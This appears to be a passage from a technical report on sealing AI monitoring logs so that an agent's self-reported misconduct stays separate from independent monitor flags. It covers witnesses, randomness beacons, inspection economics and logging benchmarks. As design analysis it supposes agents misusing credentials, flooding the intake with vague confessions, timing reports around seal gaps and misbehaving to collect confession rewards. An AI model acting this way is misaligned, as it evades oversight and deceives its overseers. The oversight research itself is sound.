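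Sealing triggered by the self-report also lets the operator cherry-pick among monitor runs. A monitor that flags a borderline transcript 30% of the time will flag it at least once in ten independent runs with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. The operator should therefore commit to the number of runs and the threshold, such as a majority of eight runs, before opening the report.

Exact repetition is possible, but it can reduce throughput. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs by keeping the order of additions fixed. This initially reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and later engineering lowered the loss to about 34%. Qi and colleagues instead fix the shape of the batch containing a protected request. One version of their method adds less than 1% to the delay of ordinary batching, but it guarantees identical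 output only on the same hardware and software with the same batch size. For an occasional dispute, the option that needs the fewest resources may be a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed, which *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found to replay exactly.

All of this assumes the monitor still exists. During Ayyagari's study, the provider withdrew an older model version the study had meant to include. An operator that rents its monitor from another company might not be able to re-run it a month later. Stored outputs are only a partial substitute. *NovaFabric* can replay a run from saved model responses, which shows the monitor's past outputs but not what it would have produced for a log it was never given.

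### Ways around the intake

An agent might admit in an ordinary closing summary, without flagging it, that it used a credential it shouldn't have. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* relied on a language model to sort final reports into admissions, omissions and false claims. By the time such a model detects an admission, the operator already has the report, so R is the moment the report is delivered.

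One option is to seal the records before delivering every closing message, in case it contains a confession. The delay may be acceptable. In one of the agent systems that Hua and colleagues tested, signing a receipt after every tool call added about 1.3% to the time per call, though a round trip to an outside party would take longer. If a monitor reads the whole conversation at 10:30, it will see the admission, and its flag will be derivative use. The monitor should instead be given a copy that stops just before the admission.

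A harder problem arises if the operator learns informally what the agent will report. At 10:22 an engineer asks the agent whether it used the credential, and the agent says yes. The engineer writes a flag at 10:23, dates it 10:20, and asks the agent to file a formal report at 10:25. The intake then seals the forged flag, and every check succeeds. The operator might not need to ask, because it runs the computers on which the agent writes its report. It could copy the text before the agent encrypts it, or read the agent's reasoning as the agent decides to confess.

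Encryption can't prove that nobody already knew. But when the rule sets R, it can at least count access through any channel by any person or program working for the operator. Checking for such access would require sealed records of who had access to the agent's sessions, and preferably a channel to the outside party that the operator cannot read. Regular background seals would limit the damage. A seal at 10:21 would prove that a genuine 10:20 flag existed before anyone said anything at 10:22, and the forged flag's absence from that seal would show that it was written later than its label claims.

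Agents could also flood the intake. The extra seals are harmless, since they fix the records more often, and one seal can cover every announcement that arrives within the same few seconds. Reviewers' time is much more limited. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags when people can review about 50 transcripts a week, so the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. Sealed records would keep their value as proof during that time, but the agents might continue to do damage.

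An agent could also flood the system more subtly, with vague confessions. If it files "I may have misused a credential" every minute, it will always have a report on file before any flag. A similar problem arises in antitrust law. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that a marker's scope depends on the facts the applicant gives when requesting it, and that applicants must identify themselves and report promptly. A self-report could likewise protect only the specific acts described in the encrypted text. Hua and colleagues use a different deterrent, a bond that users lose if their claim fails. A bond suits AI reporters poorly, because most have no money and a penalty for mistaken reports would discourage agents that are honestly unsure. Limiting what a vague report protects seems the better option.

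### If the outside party fails

Outside parties can be wrong about the time or unable to prove it. Sigstore, a public service for signing software, once relied on its log's internal clock. Nobody outside Sigstore could verify that clock, and because the recorded time was not part of the tamper-evident data, someone could have changed it without detection. Sigstore added separate signed timestamps to fix this.

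Using several witnesses reduces dependence on any one of them. The scheme in *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) accepts a record if at least k of n independent logs received it by the deadline. If an operator needs three of five receipts, two witnesses can be offline without delaying the intake, and backdating a seal requires three dishonest witnesses. Raising k makes collusion harder and outages more disruptive. The witnesses could also split the decryption key, with a threshold chosen the same way, so that no single one can read the report or leak it early.

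During a total outage, the operator may be holding an urgent report that it has not read. It could wait a fixed time, say five minutes, and then open the report without a seal. Seals already lodged keep their value, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note of their own anchors, so only the records made since the last seal are in doubt. An operator that wants a gap in the seals might cut its own connection and call it an outage, but the witnesses' records would show that other customers could still reach the witnesses.

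### Proving that a record is not older than it looks

A seal shows only the latest time at which a record could have been made. Including a recent log head in the record, or anything else that nobody could have known beforehand, shows the earliest time. Bennett compares a seal to a postmark, and the included information to the day's newspaper in a kidnapper's photograph of a hostage.

A public random value can replace the newspaper. The U.S. standards agency NIST runs a prototype service that publishes a signed and time-stamped 512-bit random value every 60 seconds, as described in *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*. Suppose the agent includes the 10:24:00 value in its report before encrypting it. Nobody could have guessed that value beforehand, so the encrypted file must have been created after 10:24:00. The outside party's receipt shows that the file existed by 10:25:03, so it was created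 within a 63-second window. *(Short Paper) Towards More Reliable Bitcoin Timestamps* (2018) describes a similar protocol that narrows down a Bitcoin block's creation time to within about ten minutes.

The lower bound applies to the finished file, but the words in it may be older. *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009) explains that a timestamp inside a signed message proves that the signature came after the timestamp, but the author may have written the rest of the message earlier. The random value, like a quoted log head, therefore does not address informal disclosure.

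A public random value is more useful when it shapes the content. Bennett proposed letting the value control a pattern of light on the scene being filmed, so that a forger would have to simulate its effects almost instantly. For AI monitoring, the value published at 10:26:00, just after the intake seal, could determine which transcripts people review and supply the random seeds for any repeated monitor runs. The operator could not know those choices when it sealed the records, and anyone could check them later. If the monitor's output is exactly repeatable, a long explanation generated from that seed must also have been written after 10:26:00. A bare "yes" is much weaker evidence, because most seeds might produce it. The application to monitors is design reasoning, and it depends on a trustworthy source of random values. The people running a source might secretly know its values in advance,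 so Bennett suggests combining several sources, which makes the result unpredictable if at least one is run honestly.

### Default rules for records in a gap

Some records will still lack a seal from before the report. Suppose all the witnesses are offline from 10:00 to 10:40, the operator opens an urgent report at 10:30, and a flag labelled 10:20 appears in the next seal. The operator has to set a rule in advance for handling such a flag.

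| Default rule | Treatment of the 10:20 flag | Who bears the risk | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed tainted | Excluded | The operator, and anyone who relies on it to act | Frequent sealing by the operator, but also reports timed for outages |
| Presumed independent | Usable | The reporter | Slow or missing seals |
| Open to other proof | Depends on the evidence | Whoever has the burden when the evidence is inconclusive | Keeping other dated records, and arguing about them |

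If a seal fails, presuming that the monitoring flags were independent of the self-report would undermine the promise. An agent can seldom refute the operator's dates, and an operator that wanted to use confessions would benefit from every failed seal. Strictly excluding unsealed flags protects the agent best, but it discards genuine flags whenever a network failure prevents sealing.

Documented practice generally puts the burden of proof on the party that keeps the records. Prosecutors carry it under *Kastigar*, and the Department of Justice's memorandum and access log are ways to meet it. The insurance system of Hua and colleagues is stricter. The provider has three days to produce its records, and if they are missing or don't match the earlier hashes, the user receives payment as though the agent had broken its promise. The law can also favour properly sealed records. Racioppi (2026) notes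 in *Mandato* that EU law presumes the integrity of data under a qualified electronic timestamp, which an approved provider must issue, though this doesn't help with a flag that had no timestamp before the report.

The most workable default for AI self-reports is probably to presume taint and let the operator rebut that presumption with evidence it doesn't control, such as an alert that another company's mail server received at 10:20. The operator chooses the witnesses, runs the logs and can add background seals, so it can prevent most gaps more easily than anyone else. If the operator skipped the intake when there was no outage, strict exclusion would be reasonable.

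This default still benefits an operator that wants its evidence to disappear. A regulator could remove that benefit by excluding the flag from decisions about the agent but allowing its use in judging how well the operator supervised the agent. But a self-report might then expose the operator to sanctions, which would give it a reason to discourage its agents from self-reporting.

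## Economic models of inspections and self-reporting

The timing calculations so far treated the reporter's choice of whether to time its report as fixed. Economists have studied how inspection schedules and offers of leniency affect that kind of choice, usually by modeling a regulator that inspects and a firm that may break a rule and may report the violation. None of the models below includes a seal, so the links to sealing are inferences from their results.

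### How much leniency a self-report should earn

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added confessions to the standard economic model of law enforcement. People choose whether to commit a harmful act, and only they know what they would gain from it. The authority examines people with probability p, pays for each examination, and imposes a sanction s on anyone it catches. People who confess pay a smaller sanction r, and the authority does not examine them.

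An offender confesses if r, the sanction for confessing, is no more than ps, the expected sanction for keeping quiet. With a fine of $1,000 and a 20% chance of examination, an offender will pay up to $200 to confess. If the authority sets r at $200, deterrence does not change, because offending costs $200 on average either way, but the authority no longer has to examine the people who confess. If 100 people out of 1,000 offend and confess, it examines about 180 people instead of 200.

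A full pardon, with r set to zero, would ruin this arrangement because anyone who gains anything from the act would commit it and then confess. A promise not to use a self-report is less generous than a pardon, because the monitors may still catch the reporter independently. Suppose they would flag the act with probability p whether or not the agent reports it, and the operator can always prove that the flag was independent. A reporter then faces an expected sanction of ps, the same as an agent that does not report. Perfect sealing therefore preserves deterrence, as the $200 fine does, although the operator might have to add a small reward to make reporting worthwhile.

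Gaps between seals upset the balance. If the operator cannot prove that a genuine flag was independent in a fraction u of cases, the reporter's expected sanction falls to p(1 − u)s. When u is one half, the expected sanction is $100 instead of $200. This makes reporting more attractive, but also the act itself. If the reporter knows when the seals occur and can always fit its flag and its report between two of them, u rises to 1 and the expected sanction falls to zero.

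Kaplow and Shavell also discuss how the discount for confessing should depend on when the offender confesses. It should be large if the police have little evidence, as they do just after a crime, and small if they have already gathered a lot. An intake seal would make that rule practical for AI self-reports, because the snapshot shows how much the monitors had found when the report arrived.

Their argument that confessions save money applies only partly to AI. They note that confessions may save nothing when officers watch every driver from the roadside, because watching the remaining drivers takes just as many officers. An automated monitor that reads every transcript is like those officers. Human reviewers, who can read only a tiny share of transcripts, are closer to the examiners in the model, so self-reports would mostly save reviewers' time.

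### Predictable or random inspections

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a firm whose product is either high or low quality. Quality changes at random moments, and the firm's hidden effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. A regulator can reveal the true quality through a costly inspection, and it commits to its inspection policy in advance.

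The firm will keep working only if the next inspection is always close enough that today's effort will probably still show. With periodic inspections, the firm is most tempted to slack just after an inspection. The regulator must space inspections closely enough to deter slacking then, which makes them more frequent than necessary for the rest of the cycle. If inspections instead arrive at random with a constant hazard rate, the expected wait is always the same, so the regulator avoids this excess.

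Random inspections can motivate the firm with substantially fewer inspections than a periodic schedule needs. In the model, an inspection t years away motivates the firm with strength e^(−(r + λ)t), where r is the rate at which the firm discounts the future and λ measures how quickly quality changes. The average strength must never fall below a threshold q, which depends on the cost of effort. If r + λ = 1 and q = 0.5, periodic inspections can be at most ln 2, or about 0.69, years apart, which requires at least 1.44 a year. Random inspections at a rate of m a year have an average strength of m/(m + 1), so one a year is enough.

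Periodic reviews do better than random inspections if the regulator mainly wants information, for example to help students choose between schools. Just after an inspection, everyone knows the school's quality and a second inspection would reveal almost nothing. Uncertainty then builds up, so a regulator that waits learns more for the same money than one whose random inspections sometimes come too soon.

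If both aims matter, the best policy can combine the two. The regulator gives a firm a fixed break after each inspection, inspects it with some probability when the break ends, and otherwise moves it to a list of firms that it inspects at a constant hazard rate. With the same numbers and a break of 0.3 years, it would inspect 35% of firms at the end of the break and the rest at an average rate of one inspection per firm per year.

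A fixed break helps a reporter that times its report around visible seals. But it does less harm in this model because quality persists, so the next inspection can still reveal neglect during the break.

The best inspection schedule also depends on the type of work. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) cites a result for inspectors who can commit to a schedule but cannot see whether the agent is working. According to that result, predictable inspections are best for an agent that must achieve a breakthrough, such as a start-up searching for a discovery, and random inspections are best for an agent that must avoid a breakdown, such as a bank managing its risks.

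This is because an inspection can expose a shirking agent only if the project is still running. A bank that neglects its risks may well fail before a distant inspection, so only an imminent inspection worries it much. A start-up that does no research will not make the discovery that would end the project, so a distant inspection remains a threat.

Let x be the inspector's expected cost of a planned inspection, as a fraction of its full cost. It falls from 1 towards 0 as the date moves further away, because the inspector discounts the future and the project may end first. Suppose the threat to a shirking bank fades twice as fast as this cost, so that it equals x². An inspection fixed at x = 0.5 then carries a threat of 0.25. Tossing a coin between dates with x = 0.25 and x = 0.75 has the same average cost, but raises the average threat to (0.0625 + 0.5625)/2, or about 0.31. For the start-up,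 suppose the threat fades half as fast as the cost, so that it equals √x. The threat is then about 0.71 with the fixed date and 0.68 on average with the coin toss.

If a coin toss decides between an early and a late inspection date, a bank that gets past the early one knows it is safe until the late one. Inspecting at a constant hazard rate spreads out the dates and never gives the bank that assurance. An AI agent that looks after a database seems more like the bank than the start-up, but the argument depends on the agent wanting its project to continue, which may not be true of a deployed model.

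### When the inspector cannot commit

The models so far assume that the inspector keeps to its announced policy. Achim and Knoepfle drop that assumption. Their opening example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people, after the U.S. aviation regulator had come to rely on manufacturers to certify their own aircraft.

In their model, the firm's effort makes compliance likely but not certain. The firm always knows whether it is complying and reports this to the inspector, who can check only by paying for an inspection. The inspector can impose fines up to a limit. In the best equilibrium for the inspector, the firm always makes full effort and tells the truth.

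While the firm reports compliance, it pays no fines and the inspector visits at regular intervals. When the firm admits a breach, it pays a lump sum, followed by a steady fine until it complies again. The inspector stops visiting during this period because the firm would gain nothing by falsely claiming a breach.

The lump-sum fine for self-reporting grows with the time since the last inspection. If it didn't, a firm that had just fallen out of compliance could stay silent and hope to fix the problem before the next inspection. Because the fine rises, the firm pays more if it delays its report.

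Because the firm tells the truth, the inspector already knows what each visit will find, but it still visits to show that it is watching. If it missed a scheduled visit, the firm would notice and stop making an effort. If visits were random, the firm could not tell a skipped inspection from a long chance gap between visits, so the inspector would be tempted to save money by skipping some. An inspector that cannot commit will choose at random only between dates that cost it the same, so it may as well settle on one of them.

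If the inspector could commit to an inspection plan, random visits would cost less. The firm would then always face the threat of an immediate visit, and the inspector could drop the lump-sum fine. Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make such a commitment credible. One body can plan the inspections and another carry them out, as in German banking supervision, where the European Central Bank or the financial regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank performs them. An inspector responsible for many firms can also inspect a fixed share of them and publish the results.

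An operator that promises to seal records at random times has the same credibility problem. Having an outsider draw the times resembles the German solution. An operator running thousands of agents could also publish how many transcripts human reviewers read each week, so that outsiders could check the total without knowing which agent would be reviewed next.

Sealing should continue after a confession, even if inspections pause. Otherwise, an agent could admit a minor breach to stop the sealing, then do something worse while new records went unsealed.

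### Making delay costly

An offender may wait to confess even if there is no inspection or seal to avoid. In Kapon (2022), *Dynamic Amnesty Programs*, offenders decide only when, if ever, to report. Each offender's return from crime starts high and drops to a low level at a random time. The regulator cannot see these returns. It catches offenders at a constant rate and commits in advance to the penalty for reporting at each date.

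If an amnesty is always open on the same terms, offenders can profit while returns are high and report once returns fall. Similarly, an AI agent that could always confess on the same terms could use a forbidden credential until its task was done, then confess. A one-time amnesty would bring in even offenders with high returns, but it would give later offenders no reason to report. Under the best policy in Kapon's model, the penalty for reporting falls gradually to a minimum, jumps back up, and starts to fall again. Offenders with low returns report at once, and those with high returns report at the end of the cycle, when the penalty is lowest.

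The falling penalty follows the same logic as the $200 fine. Suppose an offender gains nothing more from its crime, the penalty for self-reporting will eventually fall to zero, and the regulator has a 30% chance of catching the offender before then. Ignoring discounting, the offender will report now if the penalty for doing so is at most 30% of the maximum. The chance of being caught shrinks as the end of the cycle approaches, so the penalty for self-reporting must shrink too.

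In *Inducing Environmental Disclosures*, Wang, Sun and de Véricourt (2016) model a firm that alone knows when an environmental hazard, such as a leak, has occurred. The regulator inspects on a schedule and offers a reward for disclosure, either a payment or a reduced fine. In the policy they derive, the reward shrinks until the next inspection, then returns to its highest level if the inspector finds nothing.

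The reward for self-reporting has to fall at least as fast as the firm gains from waiting. ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018) explains that the rate of decline depends on that gain and that the reward reaches zero when the inspection takes place. Suppose hiding a leak saves the firm $1,000 a day and inspections come every 30 days. Ignoring discounting, the reward would start at $30,000 and fall by $1,000 a day, so the firm would gain nothing by waiting.

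Such a reward would fail if it returned to its highest level after every seal. A firm with a leak on day 29 cannot safely wait for the higher reward on day 31, because the inspector may find the leak on day 30. Sealing the records involves no such search, so an agent whose act no monitor had flagged could wait for the seal and collect the full reward a minute later. The operator should instead reduce the reward according to the time since the act, which the log can show once the agent has confessed.

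Paying for confessions could also lead an AI agent to misbehave in order to collect the payment. This problem doesn't arise in the model because, according to ESMT Berlin, it covers hazards beyond the firm's control, such as equipment failures, so a payment cannot tempt the firm to cause one. Reducing the penalty when an agent reports promptly is safer than paying it to report, provided that the agent is still worse off misbehaving and confessing than not misbehaving.

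A deadline is simpler than a shrinking reward, but it leaves an agent no reason to report once it has passed. If protection lasts ten minutes from the act, an agent that recognizes its mistake only after twenty minutes is better off staying silent. Even within the ten minutes, an agent has no reason to report in the second minute rather than the ninth. Vague conditions cause a different problem. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reports that the U.S. Department of Justice expects companies to disclose misconduct very early but has not clearly defined what counts as timely. One lawyer told it that companies must often come forward before they have finished investigating.

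An operator could also give extra credit to reports that arrive before any monitor has flagged the act, with an intake seal to prove the timing. If monitors catch a hidden act at a rate of 2% a minute, an agent that delays by a minute loses about 2% of the extra credit on average. It will report at once if that loss exceeds what it gains by waiting. The operator would not need to set a deadline, and agents would have no reason to wait for a flag before reporting, because the flag would end their chance at the extra credit. But the rules would have to exclude vague flags, or the operator could use them to avoid ever giving the credit.

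These incentives do not always produce full honesty. In Kim (2015), *Time to Come Clean?*, a firm decides when to disclose a random breach, and the regulator chooses between periodic and random inspections. When firms time their disclosures opportunistically, only some breaches may come to light, and a regulator that threatens larger penalties may also have to inspect more often. According to Achim and Knoepfle's summary of Kim's model, random inspections are the better incentive when truthful disclosure is achievable, and periodic inspections are better when fines are too small to achieve it.

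### Where seals differ from inspections

Unlike an inspection of a firm, sealing monitoring records cannot uncover what has been hidden. If no monitor ever flags an act, sealing the records every minute makes the agent no more likely to be caught. The monitors provide the deterrence, and sealing determines how much of it remains after a self-report. The results on random and periodic inspections therefore apply most directly to the monitors, especially to how people choose which transcripts to read.

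Seals also cost far less than inspections. Varas and colleagues point out that a regulator could always motivate a firm by inspecting very often, but the cost would be too high. An operator can afford to seal records very often. Human review remains expensive, so it still matters whether reviews are random or predictable.

Sealed logs can also make predictable reviews more effective. Varas and colleagues describe the danger of "window dressing", in which a firm improves just before a scheduled inspection, as when a restaurant cleans its kitchen the night before. An agent cannot remove its 10:05 database access from a log the operator has already sealed, so a reviewer who arrives on a known date and reads the whole sealed history will see what the agent did between reviews.

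The biggest doubt is whether an AI system responds to these incentives at all. The firms in these models know the policy, compare expected costs, and care about their own future. An AI system may not know when the next seal is due, remember earlier penalties, or care whether it is retrained. Even some human offenders underestimate the risk of punishment or don't realize they have broken a rule, as Kaplow and Shavell note.

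Larger penalties also reduce how often inspections are needed. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, random inspections must occur at a rate of rB̄/(B − B̄), where r is again the discount rate, B is the largest loss the inspector can impose, and B̄ is the smallest loss that could induce compliance even if everyone could see whether the firm complied. If B is twice B̄, the required rate equals r. If B is only 10% larger than B̄, the rate is ten times r, and if B is below B̄, no schedule works. B may be close to zero for an AI model if the penalty takes away nothing it values.

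The formulas may describe training better than they describe a single decision by a deployed model, because rewards can change how often a model confesses even if it never calculates ps. Seal times would affect this process only if the developer made the reward depend on which evidence it could prove.

The models fit the operator better than they fit its agents, because the operator is an ordinary firm. If a regulator offers a flat discount for disclosure, the operator can hold back an agent's confession until an audit is near. Achim and Knoepfle's rising fine would give the operator a reason to pass the confession on at once, as long as disclosing still cost less than the expected penalty for staying silent.

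## Measured performance of sealing and timestamping systems

Sealing should require far fewer resources than inspection, but an operator can seal records every few minutes only if each seal takes little time, money and storage. Researchers have measured these requirements for several systems built for AI agents. Two older systems, which protect Linux logs and website certificates, show the intervals engineers choose in practice.

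### From three records to one code

Suppose the operator's log for the credential example holds three records:

1. 10:05: the agent opens the customer database with the credential.
2. 10:20: a monitor flags the access.
3. 10:22: a reviewer opens the flag.

The operator first hashes each record. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte code and is designed so that finding a second record with the same code is infeasible.

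In a hash chain like the one described earlier, the operator computes code 1 from record 1, then code 2 from record 2 and code 1. The operator then computes code 3, the log head, from record 3 and code 2.

A chain is awkward for checking a single record, because an outsider has to work through every later record to connect it to the log head. A real log may contain thousands of records, many of them confidential.

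A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. If the three records have hashes A, B and C, the operator hashes A and B together to get P. C has no partner, so the operator hashes it with a copy of itself to get Q, then hashes P and Q together to get the root. To check the flag, an outsider needs only the flag, A, Q and the root. The outsider hashes the flag to get B, hashes A and B together to get P, and checks that hashing P and Q together gives the root. Records 1 and 3 stay private. The proof in this example is A and Q. For a batch of 100 records, it contains seven hashes, or 224 bytes.

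The operator then links the batches' roots and anchors the result, as described earlier. The outside party that receives the anchor could be a timestamp authority, a service that follows an internet standard called RFC 3161. The operator sends it only the 32-byte code, so the authority never sees the records. The authority adds the time, signs both and returns a token that anyone can check with the authority's public key.

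A timestamp authority does not stop an operator from sealing two versions of the same hour's log. The standard doesn't require the authority to publish what it signs, so the operator could get tokens for one log with the flag and one without it, then later produce the more convenient version. A public ledger would expose this. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' logging system, if an operator anchors two codes for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is treated as evidence of misconduct.

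### What the Agent Flight Recorder adds to each event

That system, the Agent Flight Recorder, combines all these steps in about 1,500 lines of Python. It intercepts each tool call an agent makes and writes an event with eight parts: the action the model proposed, the verdicts of any automated guardrails, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had consulted, the software versions in use, and any agent that delegated the task. The recorder can encrypt these contents and store them separately. The chain and the tree cover a small record that includes a hash of the contents.

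Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it on artificial workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls, in 30 runs with different random seeds. They began with plain logging and added one layer at a time. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event at the median and used 272 bytes. The full system took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, an increase of about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Their summary incorrectly gives the full system's totals, roughly 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the added overhead.

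The hash chain accounted for almost all of the extra time. Batching and anchoring barely changed the median because they add work only at every hundredth event. Those events took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the anchor, which an operator could do in the background. The test did not include the time to send the anchor over a network.

The researchers also replayed five runs of SWE-agent, a program in which a language model fixes software bugs. The full system added about 14 microseconds to the median. Those runs contained only 38 events, but as in the larger test, the delay was negligible compared with a tool call that reads a file or queries a database.

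The researchers estimated the cost of anchoring by sending 100 transactions to a test blockchain, measuring the computing work each one needed, and applying assumed fees. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. An anchor costs the same however many records it covers, so the daily cost depends only on how often the operator anchors. The table applies the same fees to several schedules.

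| Time between anchors | Anchors per day | Layer-2 cost per day | Ethereum cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | $0.06 | $165 |
| 15 minutes | 96 | $0.22 | $661 |
| 5 minutes | 288 | $0.66 | $1,983 |
| 1 minute | 1,440 | $3.30 | $9,914 |
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | $19.83 | $59,486 |

Moving from hourly to five-minute seals would cost about 60 cents more a day on the cheaper network. In the earlier timing example, where the report came twenty minutes after the flag, that change cut the chance of an unproved flag from two in three to zero. Fees fluctuate, but even at a hundred times the assumed level, five-minute anchors would cost $66 a day. An operator with thousands of agents can combine all their batches in one tree and anchor a single code, so it need not pay for each agent separately. On these figures, the price of anchors is a poor reason for an hour-long gap, unless the operator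 anchors directly on Ethereum.

### What the recorder detects and what it misses

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 events, editing, deleting or reordering records at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed every reordering but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last record because no later record depended on it. This is a serious weakness for self-reports because a flag raised just before an agent reports itself may well be the newest entry. Closing the batch raised detection to 100%, with no false alarms, but anchoring was still necessary to expose forked logs.

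These results come from single runs against attacks the researchers chose. They confirm that the software does what the mathematics implies, but they don't show how well it would resist a determined operator.

The researchers acknowledge that some records are always exposed before the next anchor, for up to ten seconds even with ten events per batch and one event per second. They also acknowledge that the recorder may not receive every event. If an action bypasses the software that intercepts tool calls, the recorder has no record of it to seal.

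A hash chain can fail to detect missing or false entries in a log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on the log that an agent's software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the experimenters had introduced, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder inside a secure part of the processor that can certify which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the operator had not modified the recorder. They have not built this version, and they note that a stolen key or a way to bypass the protected area would still defeat it.

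### Leaving out the model's reasoning

The recorder omits a model's reasoning text because, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues, its form varies between providers and versions, it may contain private or proprietary material, and providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

Some monitors read the agent's reasoning. Suppose the 10:20 flag rests on a sentence in which the agent acknowledged that it had no permission to use the credential. If the operator seals only the flag, an outsider who wanted to re-run the monitor would lack part of its input. The operator could seal a hash of the reasoning without revealing the text, but it would still have to keep the text, which the contract may not allow. If the model's provider never shows the reasoning to the operator, only the provider could seal it.

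The format has a place for a guardrail's verdict on an action the agent is about to take, but not for a flag from a monitor that reads the whole transcript fifteen minutes later. That monitor is not part of any tool call, so its flag would need a new type of event. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes a separate anchored stream for reports from a component that checks whether the other records are intact and complete. Flags about an agent's conduct could go into a similar stream.

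An operator that seals its monitor outputs should also store them in a structured form. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, a text search of plain logs for a guardrail's verdict returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured records returned only the relevant one. With plain logs, someone investigating a disputed self-report would have to pick the monitor's flag out of many similar lines.

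### What triggers a seal in other designs

The Agent Flight Recorder creates a seal after a fixed number of events. Other systems from 2026 use different triggers and give the proof to different parties.

In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that an agent calls does the signing. For example, when an agent queries a database, the database's owner signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and response, encrypts it for the agent's owner, and submits it to a public log that independent witnesses also sign. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge the receipt. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, and each one was 467 bytes. Figuera did not measure how long receipts took to reach a public log.

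In the credential example, such a receipt would record the 10:05 access but not the 10:20 flag. If the operator rents its monitor from another company, that company could sign a receipt for each review that includes a hash of the monitor's output. The receipt would then record the flag when it was made, with a signature from someone other than the operator. This would be a strong form of sealing if services agreed to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says services have no incentive to start issuing them.

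*NovaFabric* combines the records of a whole agent run into one package, signs it, gets a timestamp for it from a timestamp authority, and enters it in a log with independent witnesses. An early flag in a six-hour run could therefore wait almost six hours for its timestamp. The system signs packages outside the agent's process to avoid slowing the agent, but records can still queue on the way. In a test with 314 machines, the service that receives packages lost none of them but handled only about 62 requests a second, and the slowest 1% took at least 26.8 seconds. Even with fast cryptography, a system under that load could not guarantee an intake seal within three seconds.

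*NovaFabric* also keeps incomplete records. It recorded every expected model call, but captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that the test scenarios should have produced. Anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false package that passes every later check.

Racioppi's design places a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. The checkpoint permits or blocks each tool call and adds the decision to a hash chain, which a timestamp authority stamps periodically. Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could suppress records before the next stamp and recommends shorter intervals or a second signer. The paper describes performance tests but does not yet report results.

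| Design | What triggers a seal | Who holds the proof | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | A set number of events | A public blockchain | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event |
| Figuera | Each call to an outside service | A public log with witnesses | 0.45 milliseconds and 467 bytes per call |
| *NovaFabric* | A completed agent run | A log with witnesses, plus a signed timestamp | Slowest 1% of uploads took at least 26.8 seconds under heavy load |
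| Racioppi | A periodic checkpoint | The operator, with a signed timestamp | None reported |

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) stores its chain of decisions on a computer for which the agent has no credentials, so the agent cannot rewrite the record before it confesses. The system adds at most 0.03 milliseconds to each decision. Kodathala notes, however, that without an outside anchor, someone with full access to the database, such as the operator, could rewrite the whole chain undetected.

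### Fifteen minutes in the Linux journal

Almost all modern Linux distributions install journald, a logging program in the systemd package. It has an optional sealing feature for cases where an intruder takes over a computer and tries to erase the traces. At regular intervals, journald seals its log with a secret key, derives the next key from that one, and destroys the old key. An intruder who arrives later finds only the current key and cannot use it to work out the earlier ones, a property cryptographers call forward security.

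The default interval between key changes is 15 minutes, according to Arch Linux's *journalctl(1)* manual for version 261.2. The manual says shorter intervals use more processor time but reduce the period in which someone could alter the log undetected. It gives no measurements. A one-minute interval would mean 1,440 key changes a day instead of 96.

In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues give an example using the default 15-minute sealing interval. An intruder who breaks in at 8:35 finds the key for 8:30 to 8:45 and can rewrite anything logged since 8:30, but the seals protect everything earlier. Dörre and Ottenhues treat events just before a break-in as outside what journald can protect, because it seals at fixed intervals rather than after each message.

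They also found three flaws that had been present since the feature appeared in 2012. The most serious let an attacker forge past entries without the verification tool noticing. The developers fixed the two worst in version 255. The underlying cryptography was sound, but the program used it incorrectly. For more than a decade, these seals gave less protection than users would expect from the 15-minute interval. The choice of interval therefore matters little unless someone has examined the verification software.

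Journald's seals also give little protection against the operator. The same administrator creates both the sealing key and the verification key. The verification key can reproduce the sealing keys for past intervals, so anyone who has it could alter an old entry and reseal it. The manual advises storing the verification key elsewhere, but an outsider can't know whether the operator kept a copy. To prove anything about a self-report, the operator would still need to send the log head to someone else.

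The schedule also depends on the computer's clock. Poettering, in *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization*, explains that if the clock jumps forward, the program derives several keys in a row. If it jumps back, the program has already destroyed the keys for the earlier time.

Sealing a log exposes tampering only when the seals are verified. *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs*, from the documentation of the Ghaf operating-system project, describes a program that verifies them every hour and whenever the computer starts. An alteration could therefore go unnoticed for up to an hour, even if the log is sealed much more often.

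### From a day to a minute in certificate logs

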